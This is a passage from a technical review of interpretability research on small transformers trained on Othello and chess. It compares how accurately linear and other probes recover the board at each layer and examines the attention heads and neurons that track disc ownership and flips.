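| about 112,000 (all the human games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| over 20 million (all the random games) | – | under 0.1% |

A network trained on 200,000 random games still makes illegal moves more than twice as often as the championship model, which was trained on 112,000 human games. The championship model's illegal move rate of about 5% is therefore no worse than one should expect from so little data. Tournament games probably also repeat one another more than random games do, which would make the human test set easier. The shortage of data is enough to explain the weak play and could plausibly explain the low probe scores.

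Poor training explains the early peak less well, because a badly trained network could have low probe accuracy that still rises until layer 7. Saliency maps by Li and colleagues suggest that the kind of game a network is trained on matters. The maps show how much the network's confidence in a move changes when they edit each square in its activations. For the synthetic model, the important squares were almost always the ones that make the move legal. For the championship model, many other squares mattered as well, as one would expect of a network that evaluates positions. Its later layers may hold other features that displace the board state, though nobody has measured this in the championship model.

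In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin generated 5 million games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A network trained on these games played legally 99.8% of the time on games of the same kind and 98.6% of the time on unbiased ones, and linear probes read the board from it with high accuracy. So a network can still learn to track the board from predictable, lopsided play when it has millions of games to learn from. Corner-seeking is much simpler than strategy, however, because a network that knows the legal moves only needs to rank them by distance from the corner.

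Training the same architecture on 112,000 random games and probing every layer would show how much of the difference comes from data size. The table has no relative-label results for networks trained on human games, so it is unknown whether the early decline would still appear with relative labels.

The championship model also does poorly on other tests of whether it tracks the board. Cao and colleagues cite experiments by Vafa and colleagues in which this model accepted a next move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorised statistics. The championship model is a doubtful example of this, since its best published probe gets six squares wrong on an average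 board.

### Networks with fewer blocks

Accuracy measured across the layers of a single eight-block network cannot separate the effect of how many blocks have processed a vector from the effect of how many remain before the output. Comparing networks of different depths can help separate them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* covers networks with one to eight blocks and either one or eight attention heads per block, all trained on random games and probed with relative labels.

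Even the smallest network, with one block and one head, chose a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the others did so 98.6% to 99.9% of the time. Within each network, the probe was most accurate at the deeper layers. Accuracy at a given layer was about the same whatever the network's total depth. For example, the first-layer probe was about as accurate in the one-block and four-block networks as in the eight-block network, where its accuracy was 90.8%.

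The first layer of a deeper network scores about the same as the only layer of a one-block network, so extra blocks seem to continue the computation from where the shallower network stops rather than spread the same computation more thinly. The comparison also bears on the late decline, because the output matrix reads layer 1 directly in a one-block network, while seven more blocks follow it in an eight-block network. The similar scores mean that being next to the output lowers accuracy only slightly, at least for linear probes on relative labels, which agrees with the nearly flat top of the eight-block profile. The paper presents these comparisons as curves, so differences of a few tenths of a point could go unnoticed, and there are no matching results for nonlinear probes or human games.

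The shallow networks also show that a network needs only part of the board to choose a legal move. At about 91% probe accuracy, some six squares per board are wrong, yet the top-ranked move is legal about 95% of the time. A move is legal if it traps at least one line of discs, so errors elsewhere on the board do not affect its legality. Editing the board representation in a one-block network did not change its moves in the expected way, but the same kind of edit did in a network with four blocks and one head.

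### Other replications

Baldwin also trained an ordinary eight-block model on 5 million random games, a quarter of the original number. Linear probes on relative labels were most accurate at layer 6 and exceeded 97% at each of layers 5 to 8. Accuracy follows the same pattern across layers as in the other relative-label profiles but is lower. The lower accuracy could come from the model's smaller training set or from training the probes on only 10,000 games.

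A probe's accuracy can depend on how much data it was trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a relative probe on 600 games and reached 98.6% at about layer 6 of the original network, where Cao and colleagues reached 99.4% with probes trained on thousands of games. This 0.8-point gap is several times the largest late-layer decline measured with relative labels.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own eight-block model on the synthetic games and fitted separate probes for "empty", "own" and "enemy" squares at every layer. Accuracy rose with depth for both random seeds. They plot the accuracies without listing values, and their probes have a different output from the three-way probes in the other papers, so the result is evidence that accuracy rises with depth but not for any particular level of accuracy. They also used sparse autoencoders to look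 for directions that indicate stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. These directions were most common in layers 2 to 4. A property that follows from the board may therefore be easiest to find several layers before probes recover the board itself most accurately, although the two seeds differed and Du and colleagues caution that the directions may really indicate corners and edges.

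*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* makes only one layer-by-layer comparison, which is between two networks' activations rather than between activations and the board. After alignment, the vectors of a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 12-layer Flan-T5 were similar at corresponding layers, especially near the end. Both networks had trained on only 20,000 random games, and with that much data GPT-2 made illegal moves more than a quarter of the time. Two networks can have similar activations even when both represent the board incorrectly, so this comparison does not measure board accuracy by layer.

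*MetaOthello* trained new eight-block networks on standard Othello, on variants with altered rules, and on equal mixtures of two games. As in the earlier work, linear probes on relative labels were less accurate at early layers than at later ones. They were also less accurate in networks that had learned two games. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it traps, so the same list of moves can be legal in both standard Othello and this variant but produce different boards. On the squares where the boards differ, the probe for the variant was most accurate at layer 5 at every stage of the game and less accurate at layers 6 to 8. The flat top of the relative-label profile therefore holds for networks that learned one set of rules, when accuracy is averaged over all squares, but not for linear probes in general.

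A second variant removes trapped discs from the board. On move lists legal in both games, the layer-5 probe for standard Othello was about 99% accurate, in line with the 99.0% and 99.1% in the table, while the accuracy of the variant's probe fell to about 67%. After about the first dozen moves, such lists rarely occur in the variant's training games, and the network in effect represented the standard board.

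## Layer-by-layer results in chess models

The championship Othello model's low probe accuracy and early peak could come from strategic human play or from a shortage of games. Chess helps separate these explanations because Lichess has millions of human games. Karvonen, and separately Davis and colleagues, trained transformers on such games and fitted a linear probe at every layer.

### The best layer in Karvonen's networks

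Karvonen's best probe on the 8-block network classifies 99.1% of squares correctly, and the best one on the 16-block network 99.6%. Probes on networks with random weights reach 75.0% and 74.7%. On average, the probes get 16 squares per board wrong on a random network, 0.6 on the smaller trained one and 0.26 on the larger. The trained networks' probes close 96% and 98% of the gap between the random-network baselines and perfect accuracy. Errors in chess tend to come in pairs, because a probe that misses a move gets both the old square and the new one wrong. More boards are therefore entirely correct than if errors on the 64 squares were independent.

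These accuracies depend on how carefully the experimenter trains the probes. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, the January 2024 post that preceded the paper, the same two trained networks scored 98.0% and 98.6%, and the random ones scored about 71%. Karvonen then reran some of the experiments with larger samples, and the random networks' accuracy changed by four points. The post's 99.2% is for a different 16-block network, trained on games played by Stockfish. In the post, switching from human games to engine games raised accuracy by 0.6 points, as much as doubling the depth did.

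As in Othello, probe accuracy depends on how the pieces are labelled. A single linear probe for white and black pieces, trained on every move, scored 86%, compared with about 75% for the equivalent Othello probe. The chess figure is probably higher because White's pieces mostly stand in White's half of the board, so a piece's square alone often predicts its colour.

The 8-block chess network has the same depth and width as the championship Othello model, and it also learned from human games. Linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from it, with accuracy peaking at layer 6 instead of layer 4. A network of this size can therefore learn to track the board from human games. Chess and Othello differ too much for this result to establish why the Othello model did badly, but it makes a shortage of data the more likely cause.

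### Settling which layer is "layer 6"

Karvonen reports that probe accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the 8-block network and does not reach a comparable level until layer 12 in the 16-block network. It is unclear whether these layer numbers start from 0 or 1, because the paper's intervention list and its caption do not match, as mentioned earlier.

Karvonen's code repository, *chess_llm_interpretability*, shows that the paper numbers its probe layers from 1. The code numbers blocks from 0 and takes the residual stream after each one, but the script that draws the accuracy plot adds 1 to every layer number. The saved board probes for the two trained networks are numbered 5 and 11, as in the blog post, and these are the paper's layers 6 and 12. The caption to the intervention list most likely still uses numbering from 0, in which case its "layer 4" is layer 5.

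The best layer is less certain for the larger network than for the smaller one. The paper doesn't state which layer produced the 99.6%, but Karvonen calculated the larger network's piece-by-piece scores at layer 12, so that layer is presumably the best or close to it.

### The profile in numbers

The paper plots accuracy by layer as lines for four networks, two trained and two random, but doesn't list the values. The plotting script sets the vertical axis to 54–100%, so a drop of two percentage points would span only about 4% of the plot's height.

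The repository does hold numbers for the 8-block network, in a test of the probe-training code. The test trains eight probes, one per layer, on 5,000 games, using only White's moves. It compares their accuracies with stored values and allows a difference of three points, because probes trained so briefly have not converged. The stored values appear below, in percent, beside the two profiles from Davis and colleagues.

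| Network and probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *chess_llm_interpretability*, 8 blocks, linear, short training | – | 74.5 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 96.1 | | | | |
| Davis and colleagues, 12 blocks, linear | 78 | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| Davis and colleagues, 12 blocks, sparse autoencoder | – | 77 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |

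In the 8-block network, probes on layers 1 and 2 score no better than probes on a random network. This fits the earlier sparse-autoencoder result, in which layer 1 of a chess model revealed almost nothing beyond the starting position. Accuracy then climbs slowly to 86.3% at layer 5 and jumps to 98.1% at layer 6. The sixth block removes 86% of the remaining errors, reducing the average from about nine wrong squares per board to about one. No Othello block after the first produces a similar improvement.

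Short training may exaggerate this step, because a probe takes longer to fit a faintly encoded board than a clearly encoded one. The choice of token also matters. These probes read the full stop after a move number, so attention has to bring in all information about the moves from other tokens.

Accuracy falls from 98.1% at layer 6 to 97.8% and then 96.1% in the last two layers, so the error rate roughly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.9%. This 2.0-point decline is smaller than the test's tolerance and would be uninformative if the eight values came from separate runs. They appear to come from one run on the same games, so the differences between layers should be more reliable. However, the fully trained probe at layer 6 scores 99.1%, one point above the stored value, and longer training could improve the last layer by more or less than that. The two-point decline is therefore a rough estimate, though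 it is the only numerical one for this network.

### Errors by piece

At the peak layers, Karvonen also scored the probes separately for each piece with F1. Most scores are above 0.98, but they are uneven in an interesting way:

| Piece | 8 blocks, mine | 8 blocks, opponent's | 16 blocks, mine | 16 blocks, opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
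| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The probe identifies the mover's own pieces more reliably than the opponent's for all six piece types in the smaller network and for five of the six in the larger one. This may be because both networks are about to predict a move by one of the mover's own pieces. Probes on random networks score between 0.47 and 0.68 on pieces and about 0.82 on empty squares, so much of their 75% accuracy comes from the empty squares.

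Karvonen gives these scores only at layers 6 and 12. The same breakdown at the last layer would show whether the late decline mainly affects the opponent's pieces or affects all pieces equally.

### What the 16-block network rules out

Karvonen's two networks differ only in depth. In the smaller one, a linear probe applied at the full stops in the game transcript classifies 99% of squares correctly after six blocks. The larger one needs twelve blocks to reach that level, and its final probe accuracy is slightly higher.

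This rules out the idea that chess needs some fixed number of layers, and also the more intuitive idea that a network computes the board as early as it can and uses its remaining layers to choose a move. The loss depends only on the final prediction, so training doesn't reward computing the board early, and gradient descent can leave the board incomplete until a later block needs it.

*Chess-World-Model* suggests that even six blocks may be more than the task requires. Its networks had one, two, four or six layers and were trained to output the position directly. Their accuracy on unseen human games had largely levelled off by four layers. On random legal games cut to the same lengths, differences between architectures persisted up to six layers, so extra depth may still help with unfamiliar positions. Each move was also given as a single token, so the networks did not have to assemble moves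 from characters.

In the blog post, Karvonen concludes that the 16-block network calculates many things in parallel instead of computing the board before planning. The accuracy profile is equally compatible with a sequential process in which each block does half as much work. The board state might also be ready much earlier at the move tokens and reach the full stop late, or it might be present in the middle layers in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only one kind of token can't distinguish these possibilities.

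The deeper chess network seems to spread the computation over more layers, whereas the deeper Othello networks seem to continue from where the shallower ones stopped. The Othello comparison only went up to eight blocks and probed the move tokens, and either difference could matter. The chess results also come from only one trained network at each depth, so probe accuracy might peak at a different layer in a 16-block network trained with another random seed.

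### A plateau and a shallow dip in a 12-block network

Davis and colleagues trained their 12-block network on nearly six times as many games and gave it moves as pairs of squares. Its probe accuracy changes more smoothly across layers. A linear probe gets 78% from the embedding, which contains only the latest token and its position in the game. Accuracy rises to 95% at layer 6, stays there through layer 8, dips to 93% at layers 10 and 11, and ends at 94%.

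The published figures are rounded to two digits, so the drop from 95% to 93% could be anywhere from one to three points, and the recovery in the final block could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points. Davis and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.93 at layers 10, 11 and 12, so the evidence for a recovery is weak. Still, accuracy doesn't drop in the last block, where the 8-block chess network and the nonlinear Othello probe lose the most. Layers 6, 7 and 8 tie for the highest accuracy, but F1 is 0.94 at layer 6 and 0.95 at layers 7 and 8. Davis and colleagues place the peak between layers 7 and 8.

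At its best, this probe gets about three squares per board wrong, against 0.6 for Karvonen's smaller network, even though the 12-block network plays illegal moves no more often. It closes 77% of the gap between the embedding's accuracy and perfect accuracy. The test positions probably explain part of the difference between the two networks. Davis and colleagues sampled only the ends of games, when the pieces are furthest from their starting squares, and some of their tokens fall in the middle of a move. Karvonen's code cuts all games to a common length and uses all of a player's moves up to that point, including the opening. The four-point difference in accuracy is about twice the late decline in either study, so it is weak evidence about which network tracks the board better.

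Davis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no probe. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that reached the same position by different routes, and compared the cosine similarity of activation vectors within each group with that of vectors from unrelated positions. Similarity was higher within groups by 0.04 at layer 0, 0.49 at layer 6, 0.58 at layer 8 and 0.70 at layer 12. This gap kept growing through the layers where the probe loses accuracy, so the vectors depend increasingly on the position and less on the route, even as the contents of individual squares get slightly harder to read. However, sequences that reach the same position also share the same sensible next moves, so the similarity near the output could come from similar predictions. Positions that ten or more sequences reach are also probably mostly openings.

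### Probing through a sparse autoencoder

The third profile in the table comes from the same 12-block network. For every layer, Davis and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 directions, of which 10 to 20 are active at once on average. They then trained a linear probe on those directions.

The autoencoder probe's accuracy hardly changes from layer 1 to layer 6, rises to 88% at layer 10, and ends at 87%. It is well below the ordinary linear probe's accuracy at every layer, and its best F1 is only as high as the ordinary probe's layer 3 F1. Davis and colleagues write that in most cases the autoencoder probe does worse than a probe on the embedding, but their accuracies support this only at layer 1. The two are level from layer 2 to layer 5, and after that the autoencoder probe is ahead.

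They attribute the weak results mainly to the autoencoder's training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction rather than separating chess concepts cleanly, and only secondarily to lost information. Lost information may deserve more weight. A typical middlegame has more than 20 pieces on the board, so 10 to 20 active directions can't represent each piece separately, though one direction could stand for several pieces that usually appear together. Putting the autoencoder's output back into the network also raised the network's prediction loss by 0.25 on average, so the autoencoder discards something the network uses.

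Probe accuracy for the same network peaks at layer 7 or 8 with one probe and at layer 10 with another, so the peak layer depends on the probing method as well as the network.

### A network trained on few games

*ChessGPT* (Gillin, 2026), a personal project, describes another 12-block chess transformer, trained on only about 40,000 games between players rated 1800 or higher. Linear probes for occupied squares, piece locations and the full board were all most accurate at layer 4 and got steadily worse in later layers. The plots include a layer 0, which may be either the embedding or the output of the first block, so the peak is at layer 4 or 5 in the convention used here.

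Piece-location accuracy differs by only 0.003 between the best and worst layers, but this understates how much the layers differ. The probe gives 768 yes-or-no answers per board, one for each of 12 piece types on each of 64 squares. A board has at most 32 pieces, so always answering "no" is right at least 95.8% of the time. A difference of 0.003 is about 2.3 wrong answers per board, and one misplaced piece causes two, so the best layer is better than the worst by roughly one misplaced piece per board.

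Gillin also trained one probe on both players' moves, using white and black labels. This set-up lowered accuracy in Othello and in Karvonen's test. The early peak could be due to this set-up, the small amount of training, or both.

### Where the peak falls and how large the decline is

Putting these results beside the Othello ones gives a rough picture of where the peak falls:

| Network and probe | Blocks | Peak layer | Share of depth | Fall from peak to last layer |
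|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, linear | 8 | 6 | 75% | about 2 points |
| Karvonen, linear | 16 | about 12 | 75% | no figure |
| Davis and colleagues, linear | 12 | 7–8 | 58–67% | about 1 point |
| Davis and colleagues, sparse autoencoder | 12 | 10 | 83% | about 1 point |
| Gillin, linear, yes-or-no labels | 12 | 4 or 5 | 33–42% | at most 0.3 points |
| Othello, synthetic, linear, relative labels | 8 | 7 | 88% | about 0.1 points |
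| Othello, synthetic, nonlinear, absolute labels | 8 | 7 | 88% | 2.9 points |
| Othello, championship, nonlinear, absolute labels | 8 | 4 | 50% | 3.0 points |

Evidence from Karvonen's two networks suggests that probe accuracy peaks at a constant fraction of depth, but this is based on only two data points. A 12-block network with the same pattern would peak at layer 9, whereas the linear probe of Davis and colleagues peaks one or two layers earlier. The two networks with the least training data have the earliest peaks, but their probes both used absolute labels, so the effects of training data and label type are confounded here too.

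The late-layer decline in probe accuracy looks much larger in chess (about 2 points) than in Othello (about 0.1 points) when both use linear probes with relative labels. This remains true after correcting for baseline accuracy, since the decline is about 8% of the headroom above a random network in Karvonen's 8-block chess network and about 0.5% of the headroom above Garg's placement summary in Othello.

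Several differences make the chess and Othello results hard to compare directly. A chess probe must identify a piece's type as well as its owner, so if a network stopped representing the type but still represented the owner, only the chess score would fall. The chess baseline comes from a random network and the Othello baseline from a summary of the moves, and one may be harder to beat than the other. At the full stop, a chess network has to predict only the first character of a move, whereas an Othello network predicts a whole move at every token, so their last layers perform different tasks. The chess networks were trained on human games, and the synthetic Othello network was trained on random ones.

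The first of these obstacles would be easy to remove. *chess_llm_interpretability* already includes a setting for a probe that classifies each square only as white, black or empty. Running this probe at every layer on one side's moves would give a three-way chess profile that could be compared directly with the relative-label profiles from Othello.

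## How the board is assembled in the early and middle layers

Researchers understand the rise in probe accuracy best in Othello, where they have traced some of the steps that turn the move list into a board to individual attention heads and neurons. Most of this work uses the synthetic model of Li and colleagues. Blocks and heads are numbered from 1 below, regardless of the source's numbering, so the first block turns layer 0 into layer 1.

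### Which squares are occupied

In Othello, empty squares are easy to track because a square stays empty until its token appears in the move list. The network only has to carry each move forward to later tokens, which attention does.

Nanda and colleagues used the weights alone to test whether attending to a move marks its square as occupied. When a head attends to the move A4, it adds to the later token's vector the product of A4's embedding and two of the head's weight matrices, scaled by the amount of attention. For each playable square, they compared the corresponding product with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.862. A similarity of −1 would mean opposite directions, and Cao and colleagues note that two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.035 of zero. Attending to a move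 therefore pushes the later vector almost directly away from "empty", which accounts for the jump in the empty-or-occupied probe's accuracy to 98.9% before the first MLP runs.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, worked out which attention head carries which move. Their working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the move played one ply ago to head 3 of the first block and the move two plies ago to head 4. Heads 1, 7 and 8 seem to carry the older moves, though the only evidence is their attention patterns. The first MLP handles the latest move. For each playable square, it has one neuron that fires only when someone has just played there, and that neuron's output marks the square as occupied.

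This division of labour may explain the errors that remain before the first MLP. A probe that always misclassified only the square just played would be wrong on one square in 64, or 1.6%, compared with the observed error of 1.1%.

### Whose discs they are

Besides detecting that a square is occupied, the model must determine who owns the disc. It does this partly with heads that attend to every second token, and so only to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues found five such heads in the first block: heads 4 and 7 for one player, and heads 1, 3 and 8 for the other. The note on blank cells independently reports the same grouping. The other three heads spread their attention fairly evenly over earlier moves.

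*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorts the heads of its eight-block network by type. It gives percentages, which convert into approximate numbers of heads out of eight:

| Block | Attend to moves of the player about to move | Attend to moves of the player who has just moved | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
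| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In the first six blocks, 41 of the 48 heads attend to a single player's moves, and in the last two blocks only four of 16 do. The change comes at about the depth where the board probe levels off. (The paper's text describes the first four blocks as consisting entirely of single-player heads, but its own percentages leave three unclassified heads in block 1 and two in block 2.)

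The split in block 1 is the same as in the model of Li and colleagues, and the paper's two example heads from the first block, 1 and 4, also fall on the same sides. Head numbers would not normally match between separately trained networks, so the two may have started from the same weights. If so, the match is weak evidence that a network with different starting weights would divide its heads this way. The same paper's one-block network also developed single-player heads, which is better evidence that the pattern is general.

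Relative labels make it useful to have separate attention heads for each player's moves. A disc that is "mine" at one token is "yours" at the next unless it flips, so a board copied from an odd number of plies back needs its labels swapped, and a board copied from an even number of plies back doesn't. Each head applies one fixed linear map to everything it copies, so a head that always attends an odd number of plies back can have the swap built into its weights. A head that attended to both players' moves would need two different maps.

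He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found attention heads combining board information from earlier moves in an Othello network with six blocks and 1.2 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer and MLP, then traced which earlier features produced a later one. In one game, the third block's attention layer assembled part of the board state after move 8 from three sources. Head 6 copied one disc's label from move 6, which the same player had made. Head 3 copied the labels of three discs from the opponent's move 7 and reversed their ownership. Head 6 also added a disc that the second MLP had marked as flipped by move 8.

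He et al. also found that, for a head that attends to the opponent's moves, the largest contributions to the attention score between two tokens came from their position embeddings and from first-block features that mark a move as Black's or White's. Whether a position is odd or even is enough to tell the players apart as long as nobody forfeits a turn.

### Why flips are hard

A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it. For a given disc, let p be +1 if the player about to move placed it and −1 if the opponent did. Let F₁ be the number of times the player about to move has flipped it since, and F₂ the number of times the opponent has. Players can flip only discs they don't own, so the flips on any one square alternate between the two players, and the ownership r (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") is

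r = p + 2(F₁ − F₂)

The disc on e5 starts white, and each player flips it once in the opening "f5, f6". With Black to move again, p = −1 and F₁ = F₂ = 1, so r = −1, which means "yours".

The formula is a sum over past moves, with one sign for each player. Single-player heads are well suited to computing it, provided that each earlier token already encodes which discs its move flipped. Attention averages instead of summing, but the players have made nearly equal numbers of moves, so the result usually has the same sign. The hard part is therefore determining the flips, because whether a move flips a disc depends on who owned the discs along that line at the time, which depends on earlier flips.

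A transformer can't update the board once per move, as a program would, because each update would need its own block. In block n, a token can read earlier tokens only as they stood at layer n − 1. If the board after move t − 1 is complete at layer n, the token for move t can first read it in block n + 1, so the board after move t is complete at layer n + 1 at the earliest. A 60-move game would need about 60 blocks, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and Othello-GPT has eight.

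A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues argues that the network can't contain a self-contained module that calculates flips, because the module would need its own past outputs as inputs. Any board a token takes from earlier tokens must therefore be only partly computed.

### Refining every board at once

The network could still work on all the boards in parallel. At layer 1, each token would hold a rough board: which squares are occupied, who placed each disc, and a first estimate of what the latest move flipped. In the next block, the heads would collect the estimates from earlier tokens to improve the ownership labels, and the MLP would use the improved labels to recompute the latest flips. A flip that depends only on who placed the discs in a line would be correct after the first pass. A flip that depends on a previous flip would need a second pass, and each further dependency would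 need another.

Under this scheme, no single block produces the board. Accuracy should rise at every layer as each pass removes some of the remaining errors, and the last errors should be on discs with long chains of dependent flips. Accuracy with relative labels follows this pattern through layer 7. The drop in accuracy late in the game also fits, since chains can be longer by then, but late boards also have fewer empty squares, which are easier to classify.

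Nanda and colleagues found a feature that such a scheme would need. They trained linear probes to report whether the latest move had flipped each square. Most squares don't flip on any given move, so they scored the probes with F1 instead of accuracy. The columns are headed in the same way as their relative-label board scores and so most likely describe layers 1 to 8:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
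|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flipped" F1 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The score rises quickly and then slowly, much as board accuracy does, but peaks one layer earlier. It then falls 0.8 points, compared with about 0.1 points for board accuracy. One would expect an intermediate result used to compute the board to peak earlier, but the evidence here is weak because the two rows use different measures and their flat peaks are only one layer apart.

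To test whether the network uses this feature, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The predictions averaged 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

That result is less clear-cut than it looks because the "flipped" and "yours" directions may overlap. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is always "yours" to the player about to move. If the directions overlap, subtracting one would partly subtract the other and change the board label directly. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, avoided this problem by making the "flipped" direction orthogonal to "yours" before using it.

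Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc. They paired each with another legal move, for the same player in the same position, that neither flips that disc nor touches any line through it. They then compared the probe's "mine" versus "yours" score for the disc after the two moves. At layer 6 the scores differed by 13.98 logits on average, which multiplies the odds by more than a million. The probe therefore detects a single flip clearly by that layer, at least for moves 10 to 34 and the simplest kind of capture.

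### Evidence that one board improves from layer to layer

On its own, the smooth rise in accuracy is weak evidence that each block refines the previous board. Each layer has its own probe, so accuracy could rise even if every block replaced the board with a new one in a different format.

Nanda and colleagues compared the probes from all the layers and found that, averaged over squares and labels, they point in similar directions. If the direction for "D4 is mine" is roughly the same at layers 3 and 6, then the blocks in between are adding corrections to the same stored value. Move predictions decoded with the logit lens also improve steadily from layer to layer.

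*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also tests whether the network keeps a second copy of the board elsewhere. A probe trained on 50,000 games, probably at layer 6, reached 99.4% accuracy. The experimenters then deleted the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, which the paper treats as chance and as proof that the representation is unique. But 33% is suspiciously low. Unless the test set held equal numbers of each label, a probe that ignored the activations and always named the most common content of each square would score higher. Either the experimenters balanced the labels without reporting it or the second probe failed to train, so the result is weaker evidence for a single copy than it appears.

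The later single-player heads also fit the idea of refinement. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* shows a sample game in which heads in the early blocks attend to moves across the whole game, while heads in later blocks attend only to the most recent moves. Once recent tokens hold nearly correct boards, later heads can copy from them instead of adding up the game again from the first move.

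He et al. suggest that attention heads inevitably copy some out-of-date boards along with the current ones. The network usually outweighs these with more recent boards and with "flipped" features. They suspect that this balance sometimes fails and leads to wrong moves, but they leave the question open.

### Many local rules

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board and each right most of the time. They can't exclude a single compact algorithm running alongside these rules.

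*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* explains one rule in full, implemented by neuron 421 in the second block's MLP (counting neurons from zero). When someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron fires and pushes the labels of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". These squares lie in a line from A4 towards the centre. A move at A4 must trap discs to be legal, and this line is a likely place for them, but the move can also trap discs along the edge or on a diagonal. The neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it labels the squares according to the most common case.

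The neuron fired on A4 in 44 of 50 test games, and the six exceptions were exactly the games where B4 or C4 was still empty. The rule was right about those two squares in 37 of the 44 games (84%). In the other seven, at least one of the two was really "mine", and their labels took longer to settle but were correct by layer 5 at the latest.

The rule's inputs can also be traced to the first block. A neuron in the first MLP that detects the move A4 excites neuron 421. Another first-block neuron suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is still empty, using information from three attention heads. In the game where the note begins, the rule explains about 20–25% of the second block's change to the label of C4. Two other neurons that slightly shift the labels of several squares in the same line explain a good part of the rest.

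Cao and colleagues overstate this by calling it a circuit for the flanking rule (the requirement that a move trap opposing discs). Flanking depends on who owns each disc, but the neuron responds only to whether squares are occupied.

Lin and colleagues plotted the probability that a probe assigns to "yours" for every square at every layer. For many squares, the probability rose and fell before reaching the right answer, as would happen if the network combined separate rules that sometimes conflict. Averaging over thousands of positions would smooth out these changes. The researchers applied one probe, trained on a late layer, at every layer, so some of the movement could come from a mismatch between probe and layer. This is a minor concern because the probe directions are similar across layers.

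### How far the two accounts conflict

Finding local parts in a model is not, by itself, evidence against an orderly algorithm. An MLP runs once per token and cannot slide the same pattern detector across the board, so even a perfect flip procedure would need separate neurons for each square and direction. Maar writes the exact condition for a flip as rules that each specify a direction, a number n of "mine" discs to flip, and the square beyond them that must hold a "yours" disc. Each rule covers one line, and together they are the rules of Othello.

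The main disagreement is over whether the parts are exact or approximate, and depth probably explains much of it. Neuron 421 is in the second block, where ownership is still unreliable and occupancy is the best information available, so a rough rule is a sensible first guess. Later blocks have better labels and can apply something closer to the exact condition. He and colleagues found an intermediate case in their smaller network, where the second MLP marked a disc as flipped when three discs in a row had the ownership pattern that a capture requires. Three consecutive moves had placed those discs, so knowing who placed each one was enough. They do not claim that the circuit works the same way on other inputs.

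*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained a decision tree, at most four levels deep, to predict each MLP neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth block, the trees explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Neurons that fitted this well were concentrated in the sixth and seventh blocks, where they mostly detect legal moves. The paper concludes that the first five blocks build the board in a more distributed way.

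The weaker fit in early blocks is ambiguous, though, because the trees are given the finished, correct board while an early neuron works from a rough one. A neuron that follows a simple rule about its own inputs could therefore still look irregular. The paper also excludes Maar's flip circuits from its scope, because they carry ownership changes from one token to the next and don't follow explicit rules of this kind.

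The accounts predict different mistakes. If the network refines boards in parallel, the squares still wrong at layer 4 or 5 should be those with the longest chains of dependent flips. If it relies on a collection of guesses, the errors should be concentrated where the common guess is wrong, such as an edge move that captures along the edge, however short the chain. Lin and colleagues list studying the network's illegal moves as a next step. Researchers could test both accounts by sorting the probe's errors at each layer by chain length and by how unusual the capture is, using data the profile experiments already produce.

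## How results depend on the token that is probed

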